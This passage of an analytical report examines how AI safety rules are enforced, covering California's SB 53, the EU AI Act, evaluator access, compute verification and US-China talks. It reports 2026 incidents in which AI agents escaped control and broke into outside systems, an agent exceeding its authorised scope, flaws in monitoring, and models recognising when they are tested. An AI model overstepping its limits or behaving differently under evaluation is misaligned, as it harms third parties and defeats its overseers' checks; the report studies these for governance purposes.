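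Karnofsky's explanation is plausible. A company that would lose months of revenue by admitting that its model is dangerous has a strong reason to find the model safe, and it runs the tests itself. Removing the promise reduces the temptation to misreport. But Anthropic can't break a promise it has withdrawn, so its compliance record could improve even if its precautions got worse. The whaling commission achieved high recorded compliance in a similar way, by setting limits close to what whalers already wanted to catch.

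SB 53 does little to prevent such changes. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate document for the California law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against this document would probably find no violations.

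### Incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) from several companies entered outside computer systems without permission. Such an incident isn't necessarily a breach by the company, since a developer could follow every precaution in its framework and still lose control of a model. But the dates of the incidents and their disclosure do show how quickly the public found out.

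| Incident | When | Who found out | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days for the attack, 8 for its source |
| OpenAI models on Australian government websites | June | Not stated | OpenAI | At least 3 weeks |
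| Anthropic models at three organisations, during tests | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic on 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| Google DeepMind agents | Not stated | Not stated | An EU commissioner mentioned it on 9 October | Unknown |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the month of the Australian incident, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes it in a series of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July. The Google entry is based on Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian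 article about a speech by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen.

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying it, but the victim had already made the attack public. Incidents without such a conspicuous victim took longer to become public. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a new disclosure policy and promised to err on the side of transparency.

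California's 15-day limit would not have fixed most of this, because it starts when the developer discovers the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, advice for company lawyers, notes that the law leaves "discover" undefined and tells companies to define it themselves. A company that rarely reviews its agents' activity will discover fewer incidents and have fewer deadlines to meet.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI system could therefore break into another company without its developer having to report the incident to the state.

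The public will learn little from the reports that do reach California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the office only has to publish anonymised summaries (CalMatters, 2025).

### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers have also paused or stopped some of their own work, which probably cost them a good deal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In a post that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations.

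OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent went beyond its permitted limits during a training run. This time it paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

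No law required these pauses, and a fine under SB 53 would have been trivial compared with the cost of idle computers and a postponed product. Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its promise to pause. Both companies, then, have taken precautions that the threat of punishment does not explain.

However, most of these decisions followed incidents that the public already knew about, when regulators and customers were paying attention. A model that ignores its limits is also a poor product and could expose OpenAI to lawsuits, so either concern for safety or commercial caution would have led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders also cannot measure how much either company gave up, since neither has published this. A long pause over a danger that nobody outside the company knew about would be better evidence that developers restrain themselves without pressure.

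### Eleven minutes or eleven days

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $89,000 a minute. At that rate, it would earn SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation in about 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which at the same rate would be $1.41 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The actual maximum would be lower because the EU uses the previous financial year's turnover and Anthropic is growing fast.

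Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety test would delay a new model by a week, and that the delay would cost the company 10% of that week's revenue, or about $90 million. If the fine is all the company has to lose, it would save money by violating SB 53 once, even if it were certain to be caught. By the deterrence inequality, the EU's maximum fine would deter the company if the chance of detection were above about 6.4%. If the company expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be above 64%.

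California could raise the total by proving many violations, but it would have to find them first. The EU's power to restrict access may worry companies more than its fines. A company that earns a tenth of its revenue in Europe would lose far more than 11 days' revenue if it lost its customers there for a year. Similarly, holding a tanker in port can cost its owner more than a fine.

Breaking a safety rule can also hurt the developer itself. If thieves steal a model's weights, the company loses something it spent billions of dollars to make, so it has good reason to guard them even when no regulator is watching. It has much less reason to worry about harm to strangers. Hugging Face and the Australian government suffered part of the harm from OpenAI's failures, although OpenAI has since suffered some of it too, through lost training time and legal trouble.

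### The first enforcement actions

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Reuters describes this as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a whole community. Neither claim is under SB 53 itself.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If the figure is right, a state investigation uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. But the count is OpenAI's own, and IBTimes UK cautions that the cases are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.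 The total also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's office says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

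California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a California case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, they counted individual pieces of marketing material, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $300 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court order on how it tests models, which could change its conduct more than the penalty would.

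The EU has moved more slowly. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release.

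In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed the requests but not the planned proceedings.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act contains exemptions for research and the incidents happened during testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. If they are right, the EU's large fines don't apply at the stage when the 2026 incidents occurred.

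US federal rules could still change. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, and members of Congress are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

### Evaluators whom the companies invite

Independent audits would help to show whether developers follow their frameworks, but for now evaluators need a company's permission to enter. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to pilot a new kind of review. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information,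 and the evaluators weren't free to say where it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. In August they published a great deal about how the agents involved in the attack had behaved, but three people cannot audit a large company in six days.

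In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will review the company's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse how models work internally during training.

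OpenAI told ITPro that assessors will get source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and approves in advance the models, documents and researchers available to Transluce. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But Mowshowitz, who welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised. He adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The public could therefore learn little about compliance from their reports, even if it learns much about the models.

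Apollo has better terms than the researchers in the summer review. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that a firm should not be an embedded evaluator for a developer with which it has other significant business. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, who reported far too many legal readings. This similarity is a good reason to have somebody else repeat some of Accenture's tests, though it doesn't show that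 Accenture will be lenient.

Evaluators and developers have also argued over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic says it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it does not seek the right to approve the full text.

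Testing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, even when the evaluator has complete freedom. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test. A model may behave differently under test without anyone having intended it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test.

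### Employees who speak to outsiders

Employees can see many things that visiting evaluators miss. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to the employer's action, the company must prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 does not offer informants a reward like the one American judges can give to sailors who report illegal dumping.

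Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. The final version covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegality but not of every danger. That engineer might have no protection for reporting a broken voluntary promise, because breaking one is often legal.

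In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it did so because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and such fear could make the new evaluations less useful whatever the reason for the dismissals.

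SB 53 may not help people in their position even if their account is correct. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. An OpenAI employee who wants the law's protection and doubts that managers will act therefore has to go to the government. Bonta's office, which is suing the company, has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch.

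## Do detection, few actors and clear costs hold for AI development?

Regulators depend on insiders at AI companies because outsiders can see the equipment used to develop AI much more easily than the work done with it. A regulator can demand records and question staff at companies in its own country, but a government usually can't do this in a rival country. The same rule may therefore be fairly easy to check at home and very hard to check there.

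### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. A few factories make these chips, companies pay billions of dollars for them, and the buildings that hold them need a lot of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how many of these chips outsiders have traced. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to an owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

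They measure a site's computing power against the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. In one study of satellite images, a program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a study that used public data. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out that a determined state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

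Electricity records can narrow the search. By a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, but so did many smelters and paper mills. The records show how much power a building uses but not what for. A foreign inspector also needs the electricity company's cooperation to see them.

Outsiders can't see how a company trains a model, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. They also can't see unpublished test results or what a company does with a model before release, when most of the 2026 incidents happened. Several rules rely on the amount of computing used in training, but developers supply this information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures.

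### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Most proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI start with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says inspectors would have to confirm that declared work follows the rules and that nobody is doing undeclared work at a known or hidden data centre. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks.

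| Layer | What it would check | Readiness | Does it need the state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data a chip has used | Needs research, and some chips may need replacing | Yes |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs research, but could fit existing chips | Yes |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and a computer that both sides trust | Yes |
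| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Could start soon | Partly, because informants need protection |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Could start soon | Yes |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already exists | No |

The layer that uses power meters works much like nuclear accounting. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its operator declares jobs that used 7 million, leaving 200,000 unexplained. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust to check that the results match. They use the power readings to check that the chips did no more work than the operator claims. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the unexplained chip-hours amount to about 3 × 10²³ calculations, far too few to train a frontier model.

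The method gives less assurance at larger sites. If 100,000 chips run for a year and the inspectors' measurements are off by 1%, the error covers almost 9 million chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is more than the 10²⁵ at which the EU's stricter duties for AI models start. Plutonium accounting has the same weakness at large plants.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years for enough chips to carry them. By that estimate, a project that began today would take at least five and a half years.

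Checking a chip's location is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term.

Inspectors could begin with much simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says they could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, if the host government let them in. It favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather AI chips into declared sites. Its commentary calls this the only feasible option at present, short of destroying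 existing stocks, because current chips have such limited security features.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but a slower connection to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to train a large model efficiently with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful, because developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips.

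All these methods check computing, which is only one source of progress in AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that models would keep improving through better data and algorithms even if a treaty limited computing. It lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of code and sting operations. An idea for a better algorithm can spread in a conversation, so these checks would require much more access to researchers' work than counting chips does. A national regulator might get that kind of access to a company, but a rival government is much less likely to get it.

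### What a test result can prove

A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Inspectors would have to make sure that the developer tested the same model it planned to release, and that neither side could steal or alter anything during the test. Scher and Thiergart think basic technical tools for this will be available soon, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They are less hopeful about the tests themselves, because the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

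One difficulty is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may do better.

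The study measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in it. Even so, the result weakens any rule that relies on good behaviour in tests. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and inspectors can similarly watch how people actually use an AI model, but only after the developer has released it.

### Few developers and fewer chip makers

Five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI) train models at or near the frontier. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are not far behind. That makes roughly five to ten developers, depending on how far behind the frontier one can be and still count, which is far fewer than the 230 organisations in the American select agent programme.

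Chip production is even more concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complicated to build in secret. A treaty could therefore track new chips from the start, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could stop production altogether as a last resort.

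This last resort is less credible than it sounds, because TSMC also makes chips for phones, cars and much else. Governments would be as reluctant to close its factories as they are to close any other firm that nobody can replace. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether their measures are technically possible, and they acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles may matter sooner than technical ones.

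American export controls are a partial test of how well governments can control a concentrated supply chain. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The historian Chris Miller wrote in a November 2026 column in the newspaper Al Bayan that foreign data centres and smuggled chips may supply half or more of China's computing capacity. Renting computers abroad was often legal, so his estimate does not measure breaches alone. Renting also means that tracing a chip to its owner may not reveal who is using it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

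### How quickly capabilities spread

The frontier may have few developers, but the abilities they create soon spread to others. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap for a particular dangerous ability may be longer or shorter than the gap in overall test scores. If four months is roughly right, a rule that binds only the leading companies controls an ability for about as long as a thorough investigation takes.

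The computing needed to reach a given level of performance also falls as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Suppose a dangerous ability takes the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to train today. At the central estimate, 10,000 would be enough in a little over two years, and the site would be close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find. This would take about 17 months at the fast end of the range and nearly four years at the slow end. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

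The number of actors depends on what the rule covers. The most capable models may still come from only a few companies, because each generation costs so much to train. But more and more actors can build models at any fixed level of danger, and each will be harder to find. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten think detecting hidden sites will fail before the other parts of a treaty do.

### The cost of waiting while rivals proceed

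Keeping a Mars lander clean costs a space agency roughly 1 to 5% of the mission's budget, and about the same whatever other agencies do. How much an AI developer loses by complying depends heavily on its rivals. If its closed model is four months ahead of the open-weight ones, a delay of only six days uses up 5% of that lead. After a four-month delay, the developer may release a model that is no better than one customers can download.

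Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of extra testing costs a developer $50 million if its rivals also wait, but $1 billion if they don't. If the rivals wait, the maximum EU fine worked out earlier for Anthropic, about $1.4 billion, would deter the developer from skipping the tests as long as the chance of detection were at least 4%. If they don't wait, the chance would have to be about 71%. With the same fine and inspectors, a rule that binds every rival is therefore much easier to enforce than one that binds only some.

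Restraint may cost less than developers claim. They can run some tests while they finish a model, and customers may pay more for a reliable one. Carelessness can also cause delays, as when OpenAI lost weeks of training after its incidents in 2026. However, no developer has published what its safety work costs, and the added loss if a rival got ahead would be hard to measure even with honest accounting.

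Governments reason similarly. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to retreat from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. They argue that verification could reduce this fear by showing each side that the other was also holding back. Verification could not help if one government cared more about getting ahead than about both being careful.

### Who would bear the harm?

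Unlike a researcher who mishandles a lethal virus, an engineer who skips a safety test on an AI model is in no special danger. If somebody later uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, patients will suffer most of the harm.

Lawsuits could in theory make the developer pay for all the harm its model causes. Miller puts the value of Anthropic after its stock market listing at $1.5 trillion, so it might be able to pay for a disaster that cost $100 billion, if the victims could prove that its model was responsible. It could not pay for a pandemic that cost several trillion dollars.

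If people lost control of AI altogether, the developer's managers would suffer along with everyone else. That gives them a strong reason for caution, but only if they believe the danger is real and think their own restraint would reduce it. A manager who expects a rival to build the same system a few months later may see little point in waiting.

### Would everyone agree that a rule had been broken?

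A tanker either has segregated ballast tanks or it doesn't. A limit on training computing looks almost as clear, but people dispute where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals to ban training above a certain amount of computing, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference.

The choice of limit also determines whether anyone could detect a breach. At the speed assumed earlier, exceeding 10²⁷ calculations within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, and satellites would probably find a site that large unless somebody hid it. Exceeding 10²⁴ in the same time would take about 80. The draft treaty with the lowest limit would therefore require monitoring of groups of 16 or more H100s.

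Even an undisputed count of the computing used in training may be a poor measure of danger, because a model trained with more computing is not always more dangerous. A limit based on what a model can do would be a closer measure, but a developer and its critics can disagree about how it applies, as OpenAI and The Midas Project did over which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex required. National regulators can ask a court to settle such a dispute, but the United States and China have no court that both would accept.

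### Is verification possible at all?

The more hopeful researchers rely on hardware being concentrated. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even if they needed an agreement very soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address each problem they identified, but warn that parties could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

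Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control is not ready for AI. Arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts from both sides can check against an objective standard. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument gives a comparable reading of whether an AI system will cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty.

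The two sides are partly talking about different rules. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, so the objection about missing measurements matters little for a limit on computing, but much more for a rule that models must be safe or that companies must train them in a certain way. The hopeful proposals also assume that governments want to be checked. Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume strong political will, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. Even the best methods for counting chips will be of little use if rivalry keeps inspectors out.

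### The US-China talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any limits on its development. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for communicating about incidents.

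US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help a careful developer, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to run the tests.

The incident channel will work only if each government learns of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In the United States, state laws currently impose the duty to report, and California's may not cover an AI system that breaks into another company. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, suggests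 in the same article that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi did say publicly that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

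Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't defined a major military action or said how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is involved in some sense, and a foreign government can't tell from satellite images whether he thought about it. The agreement may still be useful if commanders on both sides take it seriously, but at present it is harder to check than the ban on biological weapons.

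Rivalry over chips has continued alongside the talks. The new American limits on remote access came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China opposed them. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

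### AI beside the earlier cases

AI companies and a possible agreement between states have separate rows here because the conditions differ so much between them.

| Case | Are breaches likely to come to light? | Do penalties matter? | Few actors? | Does a breach hurt whoever commits it? | Is the cost of complying clear? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landers | Mostly through insiders | Partners can withhold help | Yes | Yes, if the lander looks for life | Yes, about 1–5% | Apparently good, with some lapses |
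| Registered pathogen laboratories | Lasting faults, yes; brief lapses, no | Yes, for those that need grants | No | Yes, if staff know the danger | Not measured | Unknown for daily work |
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes at declared sites, while inspectors have access | For some states | No | Seldom | Mostly | Good at most declared sites, with serious failures in Iraq and Iran |
| CFC-11 production | Yes, but after years | Yes, once officials find the factory | No | No | Yes | A large breach, which then stopped |
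| Tanker discharge limits | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Yes | Poor |
| Tanker equipment | Almost certainly | Yes, ports can hold the ship | No | No | Yes, $5 million a ship for segregated tanks | 94–98% compliance |
| Gujarat factories | Rarely, when they pay their own auditors | Only for the dirtiest | No | No | Not measured | Poor |
| American nuclear plants | Usually | Yes | Yes, 26 utilities in 2011 | Yes | Not measured | Improved, with serious lapses |
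| Biological weapons | Rarely | Hardly | Yes, in the 1970s | Seldom | No | A huge Soviet breach |
| Safety rules for AI companies | Some, often through insiders or victims | Weakly in California, more in the EU | Yes, at the frontier | Partly | No, it depends on rivals | Short and mixed |
| A US-China limit on AI training | Perhaps at large sites, rarely at small ones | None agreed | Yes, for now | Partly | No, it depends on the rival | No such limit exists |
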